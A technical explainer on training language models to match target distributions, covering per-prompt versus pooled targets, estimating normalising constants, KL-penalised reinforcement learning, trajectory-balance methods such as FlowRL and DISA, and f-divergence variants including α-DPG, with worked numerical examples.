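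A pooled target also depends on how often each prompt occurs in training. In the example, changing the share of engineer prompts changes the target for both professions:

| Engineer prompts in training | Shared weight | Women among engineers | Women among novelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 9% | 55% |
| 50% | 14 | 22% | 78% |
| 90% | 40.8 | 45% | 91% |

If a policy matches the target in the middle row and 90% of its users ask for biographies of engineers, only 28% of its biographies will be about women. If it matches the per-prompt target, 50% will be about women for any mix of these two prompts. The pooled reading therefore requires training prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use, and a new λ when the mix of prompts changes.

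### Estimating λ with many prompts

A per-prompt target needs a separate λ_c for each prompt, and estimating each one takes many samples. In a group of 32 answers to the engineer prompt, there is a 52% chance that none is about a woman, and then no finite λ_c gives women a 50% share. Estimating a base rate of 2% with a typical error of a fifth of its value takes about 1,200 answers, and even that error shifts the target's share by about 5 percentage points. For 5,000 such prompts, that is 6 million answers. A compromise is to group similar prompts, such as all requests for biographies of engineers, and give each group one λ.

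Estimating the shared λ takes several answers per prompt, even though λ is a single number, because the weights have to be normalised separately for each prompt. With one answer to a prompt, the weighted average of the feature is that answer's value whatever λ is, so the sample contains no information about λ.

Putting all the answers into one weighted sample, as in the method for a model without prompts, gives the wrong weight because it lets the reweighting change how common each prompt is. In the example, the reweighting would make the novelist prompt more common, but the trainer cannot change what users ask for. Since 11% of the pooled answers are about women, the weight would come out as 0.89/0.11 ≈ 8.1 rather than 14. With that weight and the real mix of prompts, only 41% of answers would be about women.

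A trainer can also avoid estimating λ by comparing observed category frequencies with the desired ones. Kulkarni and colleagues describe how to do this for both readings, by counting categories among the answers to one prompt or across a batch of prompts. However, all their experiments use the same target for every prompt.

### When no sampled answer passes

With a filtered target, if all M answers to a prompt fail the test, the estimate of Z_c is zero and the normalised pseudo-reward is 0/0. This must have happened often in the translation experiment. At the start of training, if every sentence had the average pass rate of 0.6%, about 82% of the groups of 32 answers would have contained no passing answer. Training worked anyway, presumably because what the policy learned from one sentence also helped with others.

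These zeros bring back part of the bias that dividing by Z_c should remove. At the start of training, the passing answers in a group are a fair sample from the target, and dividing by the estimate of Z_c makes their pseudo-rewards add up to M however many there are. A prompt therefore gets a full update if at least one answer passes and none otherwise. On average it gets a fraction 1 − (1 − Z_c)^M of the correct update:

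| Pass rate of the base model | 4 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 12% |
| 1% | 4% | 28% | 72% |
| 10% | 34% | 97% | about 100% |

With four answers per prompt, a prompt with a 10% pass rate counts almost nine times as much as one with a 1% pass rate. With a constant Z it would count ten times as much, so estimating Z separately for each prompt hardly helps.

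Using the same M answers to estimate both Z_c and the KL also caps the KL estimate at ln M, which is about 3.5 nats for 32 answers. The true KL of a base model with a pass rate of 0.6% is ln(1/0.006) ≈ 5.1 nats. Korbak and colleagues report that training nearly halved the KL in the translation task, but with groups of 32 answers, the measured starting value would have been too low.

The simplest remedy is a floor on Z_c. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used a minimum of 0.0001 when training a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check them. The constant ε in conditional DPG has a similar effect. Either one turns 0/0 into an update of zero, which prevents a crash, but the policy learns nothing about the prompt. A floor also helps when the only passing answer in a group is one the policy already writes far more often than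 the base model did. Both P_c(x)/π(x|c) and the estimate of Z_c are then tiny, and without a floor their ratio would give this answer the group's full weight.

The choice of baseline also affects how training treats a failed group. If the trainer subtracts 1 from every normalised pseudo-reward, each answer in the group gets −1 and its probability falls. Kruszewski and colleagues instead set the baseline for each answer to the average of the others in its group, which makes every advantage in a failed group zero.

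More samples reduce the number of zeros. Since Z_c does not depend on the policy, a trainer can estimate it from the base model in advance, or update a running average each time the prompt comes up. In the translation experiment each sentence came up about six times, so a running average would have used about 200 answers instead of 32. With an accurate Z_c, the updates are correct on average, though still noisy for hard prompts. Kruszewski and colleagues found no clear advantage in estimating Z_c from 128 answers in advance rather than from 4 during training. But they trained on problems selected as solvable, and the base model succeeded 55% of the time on average on their test problems. More samples may matter more when passing answers are rare.

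The last option is to drop the prompt, which is right when no answer can pass, as when a summary must name four entities but the article names only three. But a prompt isn't necessarily impossible because every sampled answer failed. Even if 128 answers all fail, the true pass rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. A trainer can set such prompts aside and try them again later, when the policy has improved on others. Dropping them from the evaluation as well makes the results look better than they are. If a model passes 75% of the time on 80 prompts and never on the 20 that the trainer dropped, its pass rate on all 100 is 60%.

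## Targets defined by a reward, and what a KL penalty already matches

Reinforcement learning for language models often subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. The trainer then maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖a)

where r(x) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalised version of PPO in the GPT-2 experiments had this kind of objective. Korbak and colleagues prove that maximising it is the same as matching a target distribution in reverse KL. The target is the reward-tilted one:

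p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

### The proof

The logarithm of the target is log a(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the reverse KL gives

KL(π‖p) = E_π[log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β + log Z]

= log Z + KL(π‖a) − E_π[r(x)]/β

= log Z − J(π)/β

Z does not depend on the policy, so any change to the policy that raises J lowers the reverse KL. This holds for every set of policies, including those that cannot represent the target. If the policy can be any distribution, the target is the only optimum, because the KL is zero there and positive everywhere else.

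The penalised reward, r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)), contains the policy's own probabilities, so the gradient of its expected value has a second term beyond the usual REINFORCE one. That term is −β E_π[∇log π(x)], which is zero, so REINFORCE still gives the correct gradient.

### A reward that produces an even split

The moment-constrained target has the form a(x) exp(λφ(x))/Z. It is identical to the reward-tilted target when r(x) = βλφ(x). In the biography example λ is about 2.53, so with β = 0.1 the reward is 0.253 for a woman's biography and 0 for a man's. If the policy keeps the base model's proportions within each gender, its objective depends only on the share of women:

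| Share of women | Expected reward | KL from the base model | Reward − 0.1 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 0.019 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 30% | 0.076 | 0.22 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 0.126 | 0.65 | 0.062 |
| 80% | 0.202 | 1.60 | 0.042 |
| 100% | 0.253 | 2.60 | −0.008 |

The expected reward alone is highest at 100% women, but the penalised objective is highest at 50%, where one more percentage point would add 0.0025 to both the reward and the penalty.

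The reward of 0.253 offsets the base model's imbalance and does not mean that biographies of women are better. It is therefore correct only for this base model and this β. If the base model wrote about women 2% of the time, the same reward would give a share of 20%, and with a base rate of 20% it would give 76%. With the original base model, halving β without changing the reward would give 93%.

This limits the claim by Korbak and colleagues that rewards for single sequences cannot express distributional constraints. The linearity argument proves it for expected reward alone, but their own theorem shows an exception when a KL penalty is added. The tilted target is also less restrictive than they describe, because for any target p that gives some probability to every text, the reward β log(p(x)/a(x)) makes p the optimum. The restriction is on where the reward can come from, since someone has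 to estimate λ from samples of the base model, and a rater who reads one biography at a time cannot arrive at 0.253.

When there are several prompts, using the same reward for all of them gives the pooled target. In the earlier example with engineers and novelists, that reward is 0.264 for every biography of a woman. An even split within each profession requires a reward of 0.389 for the engineer prompt and 0.139 for the novelist prompt.

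### Two correct answers

Training on mathematics or code usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the base model gives a problem's two correct answers probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and incorrect answers the remaining 0.90. With β = 0.1, the target multiplies the weight of each correct answer by exp(10) ≈ 22,026. The weights become 1,982 for the common correct answer, 220 for the rare one and 0.9 for the incorrect ones. Correct answers therefore get about 99.96% of the target's probability, still split 9:1 between the common one and the rare one.

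| Policy | Expected reward | KL from the base model | Reward − 0.1 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Always correct, split 9:1 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.770 |
| Always the common answer | 1 | 2.41 | 0.759 |
| Always correct, split evenly | 1 | 2.81 | 0.719 |
| Always the rare answer | 1 | 4.61 | 0.539 |

Without the penalty, the last four policies are equally good, and so is any other split. The penalty makes 9:1 the best split, but only by a small margin. Dropping the rare answer altogether lowers the objective by 0.0105, about as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. At β = 0.001, the drop would be only a hundredth as large.

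As β falls, the probability of incorrect answers under the tilted target goes to zero, and the tilted target approaches the filtered one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the forward KL from the filtered target to the tilted one also goes to zero. This KL equals ln(1/μ), where μ is the probability that the tilted target gives to correct answers, and is already only 0.0004 in this example. But the reverse KL from the tilted target to the filtered one is infinite for every positive β, because the tilted target always gives incorrect answers some probability. The reverse KL from a language model that can produce any text is infinite for the same reason. A trainer therefore cannot use reverse KL with the filtered target directly, whereas the forward KL used in DPG remains finite.

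Dymetman suggests choosing μ, which is easier to interpret than β. If the base model is correct with probability A, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β), so

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) − ln(A/(1 − A))

When A = 10%, the target is 90% correct at β ≈ 0.23 and 99% correct at β ≈ 0.15. If β is the same for every prompt, the target is less accurate on problems that the base model solves less often. At β = 0.1, for example, it is only 18% correct on a problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts.

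### When the target itself is concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that loss of diversity often comes from the target, so that even perfect optimisation would produce it. They compare two answers x and y under the tilted target:

log(p(x)/p(y)) = log(a(x)/a(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β

If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the base model, whatever β is. If their rewards differ, a small β greatly magnifies the difference. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the better answer becomes exp(100) times as likely as the other, more than 10⁴³. A KL penalty does leave every answer with a nonzero probability, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*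 (2025) proves from the same formula. The paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

When the rarer answer has the higher reward, which one dominates depends on β. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base model, and another had 1.0 and −5.95. Under the formula, the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. Consistent with this, the trained policy gave more probability to the first group at β = 0.15 and to the second at β = 0.10.

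Whether a 9:1 split counts as collapse depends on the goal. GX-Chen and colleagues want all high-reward answers to have high probability, and by that standard the target in the example is already concentrated on one answer. The same target is right for someone who wants to preserve the base model's variety.

Their remedy, MARA, is another reward calibrated to the base model. It picks a good answer z as an anchor and replaces the reward of every good answer x with r(z) + β log(a(z)/a(x)). In the example, using the common answer as the anchor raises the rare answer's reward from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 1.22, and the target becomes an even split. They report higher quality and more diversity for language models and for models that generate molecules. Over whole texts, however, the exact target would assign equal probability to a clear derivation and a garbled one that happens to end in the right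 answer. Training is unlikely to reach that target, because it samples from a policy that starts out fluent.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the penalty reversed to KL(a‖π), the optimum is βa(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reversing the penalty does not turn the objective into forward-KL matching. With β = 0.1, the two-answer example ends up 91% correct, and the split is still 9:1.

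### Trajectory balance

The theorem also connects penalised reinforcement learning to generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models that learn to produce objects such as molecules in proportion to a reward. One way to train them is trajectory balance. If the policy equals the target, then log π(x) = log P(x) − log Z for every text, where P(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β). Trajectory balance penalises the squared departure from this equation:

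δ(x) = log Ẑ + log(π(x)/a(x)) − r(x)/β

loss = δ(x)²

Here Ẑ is a learned or estimated value of Z. If Ẑ equals Z, the loss is zero for every text only when the model's distribution equals the target.

To find the on-policy gradient, we sample texts from the current policy and differentiate the loss for each text, treating the samples as fixed. The average is

E_π[∇δ(x)²] = 2 E_π[δ(x) ∇log π(x)]

= 2 E_π[log(π(x)/p(x)) ∇log π(x)] + 2 (log Ẑ − log Z) E_π[∇log π(x)]

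The last average is zero, so any error in Ẑ disappears. The remaining term is twice the gradient of the reverse KL, since

∇KL(π‖p) = E_π[log(π(x)/p(x)) ∇log π(x)] + E_π[∇log π(x)]

and the second term is again zero. On-policy trajectory balance therefore follows the same average gradient as reward maximisation with a KL penalty, up to a constant factor, and log Ẑ is a baseline. The value of Ẑ affects the noise in the estimates. It affects their average only if the samples come from a different policy and the importance weights don't fully correct for that.

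If a network learns Ẑ by minimising the same loss, the best value for a given policy is log Ẑ = log Z − KL(π‖p), which is below log Z until the policy reaches the target. In the two-answer example, log Z is 7.70, but the best value of log Ẑ at the start of training is 1.0. This is the average reward of 0.1 divided by β, the usual baseline in reinforcement learning.

### FlowRL, GFlowRL and DISA

Three recent methods apply trajectory balance to reasoning models and differ mainly in how they obtain Ẑ. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict log Z from the prompt while the policy trains. It proves the equivalence with reverse KL in expected gradients, and presents the method as a shift from maximising rewards to matching a distribution. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with an average of r(x)/β − log(π(x)/a(x)) over the rollout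 group, computed with the policy that wrote the answers. *DISA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates log Z before training begins. It draws eight answers per prompt from a model with 235 billion parameters, weights them by importance sampling, fits a small network to the resulting estimates and freezes it.

The table gives average accuracy on the same six mathematics benchmarks, which include the AIME competition. Each score is the percentage of sampled answers that were correct, with 16 samples per problem, or 8 in the two DISA rows.

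| Base model | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL | DISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, runs for DISA | 32.8 | 33.2 | – | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.3 | 48.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, runs for DISA | 49.4 | 64.8 | – | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.8 | did not converge | 78.3 | – |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.4 | did not converge | 83.4 | – |

FlowRL's headline gain of 10 points over GRPO comes from the 32-billion-parameter model, where PPO reached 43.3. The gain was 3.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter model, and only 0.4 when Wang and colleagues ran both methods themselves. They also tested GSPO, a reward-maximising method that uses importance weights for whole answers instead of tokens, on Qwen3-4B-Base. GSPO scored 62.7, much closer to FlowRL than to GRPO. Part of FlowRL's large lead over GRPO may therefore be due to GRPO's weaknesses rather than any general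 limit of reward maximisation.

The results for code are similar. With Zhu and colleagues' method, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached a rating of 1,549 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, compared with 1,403 with PPO and 1,314 with GRPO. GFlowRL reached 1,646 with the same model and 2,048 with a 14-billion-parameter one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, at least one of 16 programs was correct 31.4% of the time with DISA, compared with 30.9% with FlowRL, 29.9% with GSPO and 27.7% with GRPO.

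Liu and colleagues tested whether FlowRL's learned Ẑ matters by replacing log Ẑ with random noise. Average accuracy was 36.2% with the noise and 35.6% with the learned network. They conclude that the network contributes almost nothing. The derivation predicts this, because noise that doesn't depend on the answer cancels on average. DISA's margins over FlowRL in mathematics, 0.3 and 0.7 points, are also consistent with this. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that the target remains a stationary point of on-policy training when the error in log Ẑ depends only on the prompt.

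A poor Ẑ can still make training unstable. In the public logs of a FlowRL run, Liu and colleagues found gradient norms above a million in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL also caps unusually large residuals, and without the cap its score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40.9 to 37.0. Most of its lead over FlowRL therefore came from the cap, not the new estimate of Z. On the largest model, GFlowRL trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100, so that comparison probably understates GFlowRL's advantage.

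All these methods also depart from the exact theory in ways that could affect the scores. FlowRL and GFlowRL divide log(π(x)/a(x)) by the answer's length, because this log-ratio is a sum over tokens and would otherwise produce huge gradients for answers with thousands of tokens. If every answer has T tokens, the division changes the target to a(x) exp(T r(x)/β), which makes the effective penalty T times weaker. FlowRL's setting corresponds to β = 1/15, so at 1,000 tokens the effective β would be 1/15,000.

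Unequal lengths also change how probability is divided among correct answers. Suppose the base model is correct 10% of the time, and half of its correct answers have 500 tokens and half have 1,000. At zero loss, the probability of each shorter answer is multiplied by some factor, and that of each longer answer by the square of that factor. The factors must be 4 and 16 for the correct answers to add up to 100%, so the longer ones end up with 80% of the probability. Liu and colleagues call dividing by length a mild approximation when lengths are similar. They note that their theorem identifies the policy at which the loss is zero but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

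The methods also normalise rewards within each rollout group, as GRPO does. The gap in normalised reward between a correct and an incorrect answer is 2 when half the group is correct and about 3 when one in eight is, so the effective β changes as the policy improves. The experiments therefore compare complete training recipes. They can't isolate the effect of matching a distribution, since GRPO with a KL penalty also has a tilted target.

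Ratings of diversity vary more than the accuracy scores. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, a language model rated the variety of solutions on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave GRPO 1.2, FlowRL 2.6 and GFlowRL 3.9. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, GRPO got about 3.0, FlowRL 3.4 and DISA 3.7. FlowRL scored higher than GRPO in both, by 1.4 points in the first and about 0.4 in the second.

*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses forward KL with the same kind of target. Its method, DMPO, trains diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. Estimating the probability of a complete text in such models takes a lot of computation. DMPO samples answers, weights them by importance sampling and trains the model to restore masked tokens in them. It improved accuracy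 by up to 39.6 percentage points over earlier reinforcement learning methods and up to 68.0 over the base model.

### Does reverse KL lose diversity?

Liu and colleagues write that minimising reverse KL leads a policy to cover all high-reward answers in proportion. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the same divergence for the loss of diversity in reasoning models, as does *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026). Liu and colleagues' claim is true of the exact optimum, because KL in either direction is zero only at the target. The criticism concerns cases where the policy cannot represent the target or training never reaches it.

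A formula in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows how the same objective can give different results depending on what the policy can change. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often, one correct 90% of the time and the other 80%. A fully flexible policy can remove the incorrect answers within each strategy, so with a small β the strategies' shares approach a ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, or 53% and 47%. If the policy can change how often it uses each strategy but not how often each one succeeds, the strategies act like single outputs with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 0.01, the better strategy's odds then rise by a factor of exp(0.1/0.01) ≈ 22,000, and its share becomes 99.995%.

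Dymetman makes a similar argument with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy is 93% correct and almost exactly preserves the proportions of the correct outputs. Another is 98% correct but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second has the higher penalised reward once β falls below 0.05/0.78 ≈ 0.064. If a limited model can gain accuracy by giving up variety, a smaller β favours that trade, even though it also moves the ideal target closer to the filtered one. This toy example can't show how often real models face this choice, which has to be measured.

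Training is also difficult because, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out, the reward term dominates the gradient when β is small. Suppose the rare correct answer's share of the correct answers has fallen from 10% to 1%. The penalty then raises its pseudo-reward by β × ln 10, which is 0.0023 at β = 0.001, while the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer is 1. The penalty term moves the policy in the right direction on average, but sampling noise can easily outweigh it, and training may end long before it has much effect.

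In the training runs *ARMOR* (2026) reports, the reverse KL from the policy to the base model fell sharply as β increased, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The paper attributes this to lost reasoning paths. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the exact optimum can have the same asymmetry. In the two-answer example, the target preserves the 9:1 split exactly, yet KL(p‖a) is 2.30 nats and KL(a‖p) is 6.70. The forward KL is large because the target has almost eliminated the incorrect answers. To detect lost diversity, we need to compare the policy with the base model's correct answers only.

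### Training without a penalty as a moving target

Many trainers of reasoning models now set β to zero, which leaves no fixed target. Huang and colleagues show that training with binary rewards can still be read as distribution matching, with a target that changes as the policy does. An ideal update that maximises expected reward while staying close to the current policy multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The natural target at each step is therefore π⁺, the current policy restricted to correct answers.

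If ρ is the policy's probability of answering correctly, then π⁺(x) = π(x)/ρ for correct answers, and

KL(π⁺‖π) = ln(1/ρ)

Minimising this divergence means maximising log ρ, which is the objective of a recent method called MaxRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises ρ. Since ∇log ρ = ∇ρ/ρ, the two gradients point in the same direction for any one prompt, but MaxRL gives more weight to hard prompts, where ρ is small. Dividing by Z_c has the same effect in conditional DPG at the start of training.

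A gradient step differs from the ideal update. In the earlier example from Lochab and colleagues, a gradient step of size 1 raises the ratio between the two correct solutions from 3 to about 3.4, while the ideal update would leave it at 3.

Sampling noise is a problem even if every update is correct on average. Later training can correct a chance deviation if the target is fixed, but if the target depends on the policy, the deviation becomes part of the next target. Suppose the rare answer makes up 10% of correct answers, and each round refits the policy exactly to eight correct answers sampled from it. There is a 43% chance that the first eight don't include the rare answer, in which case the policy never produces it again. Averaged over many runs, the rare answer's share stays at 10%, but each run ends with only one answer, and in 90% of runs that is the common one. Real updates are much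 smaller, so the drift is slower.

Huang and colleagues prove a general result for training in which every sampled answer gets the same reward. The parameters stay the same on average, but the policy's expected entropy falls, provided the entropy is concave along the update. This holds even if every answer gets a reward of −1, although penalising the model's most frequent answers might seem certain to increase variety.

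Their remedy is a conditional KL penalty, which limits changes in the relative probabilities of the correct answers without limiting their total probability. In the two-answer example, the ordinary penalty is 2.30β for a policy that becomes always correct, even if it keeps the 9:1 split. The conditional penalty for that policy is zero, and it becomes positive only if the split changes.

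## Choosing the measure of mismatch

Forward and reverse KL belong to a large family of measures called f-divergences. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues derived one gradient formula for the whole family. With their method, f-DPG, a trainer can change the divergence without changing the target distribution.

### One estimator for every f-divergence

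An f-divergence averages a function of the ratio between two distributions:

D_f(π‖p) = Σₓ p(x) f(π(x)/p(x))

The function f, called the generator, must be convex. It must also satisfy f(1) = 0, so a text adds nothing when the policy and the target give it the same probability. If the target excludes a text (p(x) = 0), its term becomes π(x) f′(∞), where f′(∞) is the slope of f at very large ratios.

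The gradient takes three lines:

∇D_f(π‖p) = Σₓ p(x) f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇π(x)/p(x)

= Σₓ f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇π(x)

= E_π[f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇log π(x)]

To reduce the divergence, training moves θ along ∇log π(x) multiplied by the pseudo-reward −f′(π(x)/p(x)). (The pseudocode in the paper has the opposite sign, which would drive the policy away from the target. The theorem and its proof are correct.)

Adding c(t − 1) to a generator lowers every pseudo-reward by c but leaves the divergence unchanged, because π(x)/p(x) − 1 averages to zero under p. Choosing a baseline therefore amounts to choosing among generators of the same divergence. The generators below make each pseudo-reward zero where the policy and target assign equal probability.

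| Measure | Generator f(t) | Pseudo-reward | p/π = 0 | p/π = 0.01 | p/π = 1 | p/π = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −ln t + t − 1 | p/π − 1 | −1 | −0.99 | 0 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | t ln t − t + 1 | ln(p/π) | −∞ | −4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(t − 1) | +½ if p > π, −½ if p < π | −0.5 | −0.5 | jumps | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2)] | ½ ln((1 + p/π)/2) | −0.35 | −0.34 | 0 | 1.96 |

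The forward-KL pseudo-reward becomes very large for texts that the policy produces far less often than the target does. The reverse-KL pseudo-reward falls toward negative infinity for texts that the target almost excludes, but only logarithmically. The total-variation pseudo-reward is bounded above and below. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward never falls below −0.35, and it grows slowly once the ratio of target to policy probability exceeds 1.

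The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (π + p)/2. The table uses the common definition, ½KL(π‖m) + ½KL(p‖m), which is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition, but Go and colleagues leave out the halves, so their JS values and pseudo-rewards are twice as large. This factor of two hardly matters in f-DPG, especially with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales gradients, but it doubles the penalty when a trainer subtracts JS from a reward. Papers also differ in the order of the arguments. The generator −ln t gives the forward KL in D_f(π‖p) and the reverse KL in D_f(p‖π), and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) covers both orders.

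The jump in the total variation pseudo-reward keeps updates large even near the target. When women's share of the biographies is 49% and the target is 50%, the average update is 0.25 with total variation but only 0.01 with forward KL. As a result, the policy keeps taking large steps back and forth across the target.

Total variation also depends more than the others on a good estimate of Z. An error in Z rescales the average update for forward KL, and for reverse KL it adds a constant that cancels on average. For JS, it changes the shape of the measure, but the target remains the optimum. With total variation, training can stop before the model reaches the target. If the estimate of Z is 20% too low, every estimated p/π is 1.25 times its true value. Once women reach 37.5% of the biographies, both genders get +0.5, so the average update is zero. In a test where they could calculate the true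 Z, Go and colleagues found that the running estimate converged to it and that using the true value made no significant difference.

### Where the measures part ways

If the policy can represent the target, all four measures have the same optimum, because each is zero only when the distributions are identical. Otherwise, the best available policy depends on the measure.

Suppose a policy can set the share of women freely but writes both kinds of biography imperfectly. The forward KL is the sum of a term for the share and a term for the mismatch within each gender. The second term weights the genders by the target's shares, 50% each, so it doesn't depend on the policy's share, and the optimum is exactly 50% women. The reverse KL weights the mismatches by the policy's own shares, so the policy can reduce the mismatch term by writing fewer biographies of the gender it writes worse. If the mismatch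 is 0.5 nats for women and 0.1 for men, the optimal odds of women to men are exp(0.1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67, or 40% women. The mismatch could easily be larger for women if training starts from a base model that has written few biographies of them.

As shown earlier, the reverse KL to a filtered target is infinite for any language model, so it is the same for a model that fails the filter once in a million texts as for one that fails almost always. The other three measures stay finite.

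### Experiments with GPT-2 and T5

Go and colleagues compared the measures on thirteen tasks, mostly using the smallest GPT-2 and texts of up to 40 tokens. They tuned the training settings for forward KL and reused them for the other measures, which should have favoured forward KL.

In the sentiment task, a classifier gave each text a probability φ(x) of being positive. The reward was log φ(x) and β was 0.1, so the target was proportional to a(x)φ(x)¹⁰. Training with reverse KL, which here is the same as maximising reward with a KL penalty, produced the most positive texts and by far the lowest reverse KL, but did poorly on the other three measures. Its texts were more fluent than the other policies' texts but overlapped more with one another (0.70 on a standard overlap score, compared with 0.62 to 0.65). We would expect this from a policy that covers only part of the target. Training with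 any of the other measures reduced all four divergences, and JS did best overall.

In the rare-word tasks, the target required "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks", with base rates that the paper puts between 1 in 1,000 and 8 in a million. (In the samples from Khalifa and colleagues, "amazing" was about five times as common and "Wikileaks" ten times.) Each word had a filtered target and a reward-tilted one. Surprisingly, training with any of the other measures achieved a lower forward KL than training with forward KL itself. Averaged over the words, 45% of texts contained the required word after forward-KL training, 60% after total variation or reverse KL, and 66% after JS.

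Go and colleagues attribute forward KL's weaker results to its noisy pseudo-rewards, and two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the target was the original GPT-2, and the policy started as a version of GPT-2 with extra training on film reviews. Because the two had the same architecture, the policy could represent the target exactly. Forward-KL training still lagged well behind, and the policy's total variation distance from the target increased. Under reverse-KL training, the policy lost variety at first but then recovered and converged to the target. In the second test, on "amazing", batches of 2,048 texts reduced the noise of forward KL but did not close the gap.

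In the earlier example of a drifting policy, the forward-KL pseudo-reward contains a product of token ratios, and its variance rose from 0.49 at 40 tokens to 23,000 at 1,000 tokens. The reverse-KL pseudo-reward is the logarithm of that product, so it is a sum over tokens, and its variance rose only from 0.4 to 10 over the same range.

These results are evidence against one way of minimising forward KL, which is to sample every text from the current policy, as f-DPG does. Parshakova and colleagues had struggled to get this version to converge. Go and colleagues did not compare f-DPG with KL-adaptive DPG or with supervised training on weighted samples from the base model, and either may be an easier fix for noisy forward-KL training than a new divergence.

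The ranking changed somewhat between tasks:

- For biographies of scientists balanced by gender, all three alternatives beat forward KL. Reverse KL did best and came closest to the requirement that everyone be a scientist, though apparently with less variety.
- For religion, training raised the average regard for Muslims from 68% to 80% of the figure for Christians, which closes about 38% of the gap. Total variation did poorly because the policy started close to the target, where its pseudo-reward is noisiest.
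- For T5's news summaries and GPT-Neo's Python functions, JS came closer to the target than the forward KL of the original conditional method.

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task on larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models wrote more positive texts, but the measures ranked in roughly the same order. They expected this order to hold for even larger models. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the texts were only 40 tokens long, which keeps the noise problem mild.

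### α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues applied f-DPG to reasoning in December 2025. Their target for each problem is the filtered one, with a proof checker as the test. To approximate it they use the α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. For α between 0 and 1, the generator and pseudo-reward are

f(t) = (t^α − αt − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1))

−f′(π/p) = ((p/π)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

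Some papers number the family the other way round. In *APO* (2025), forward KL is at α = 1.

Their algorithm, α-DPG, drops the constant 1/(1 − α) and caps the result at 10:

R = min((p/π)^(1−α) − 1, 10)

The algorithm then subtracts the group baseline described earlier. The table gives R for an incorrect answer and for correct answers that the policy produces too often, at the right rate, and too rarely.

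| α | Incorrect | Correct, p/π = 0.01 | Correct, p/π = 1 | Correct, p/π = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.99 | 0 | 10 (capped) |
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.97 | 0 | 10 (capped) |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.90 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | −1 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

At α = 0.999, all correct answers get almost the same pseudo-reward, so training is close to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. At α = 0.25, a correct answer that the policy already generates far too often gets nearly the same pseudo-reward as an incorrect one, while a correct answer that it generates too rarely gets a large pseudo-reward.

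In an example from the paper, the base model has three possible answers, and the checker accepts the first and third. The target is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The table compares three candidate policies. The total variation and JS values are calculated from the same probabilities.

| | A: (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | B: (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | C: (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 66% | 90% | 90% |
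| Forward KL (α → 0) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 1.67 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| α = 0.9 | 3.47 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| α = 0.99 | 34.1 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
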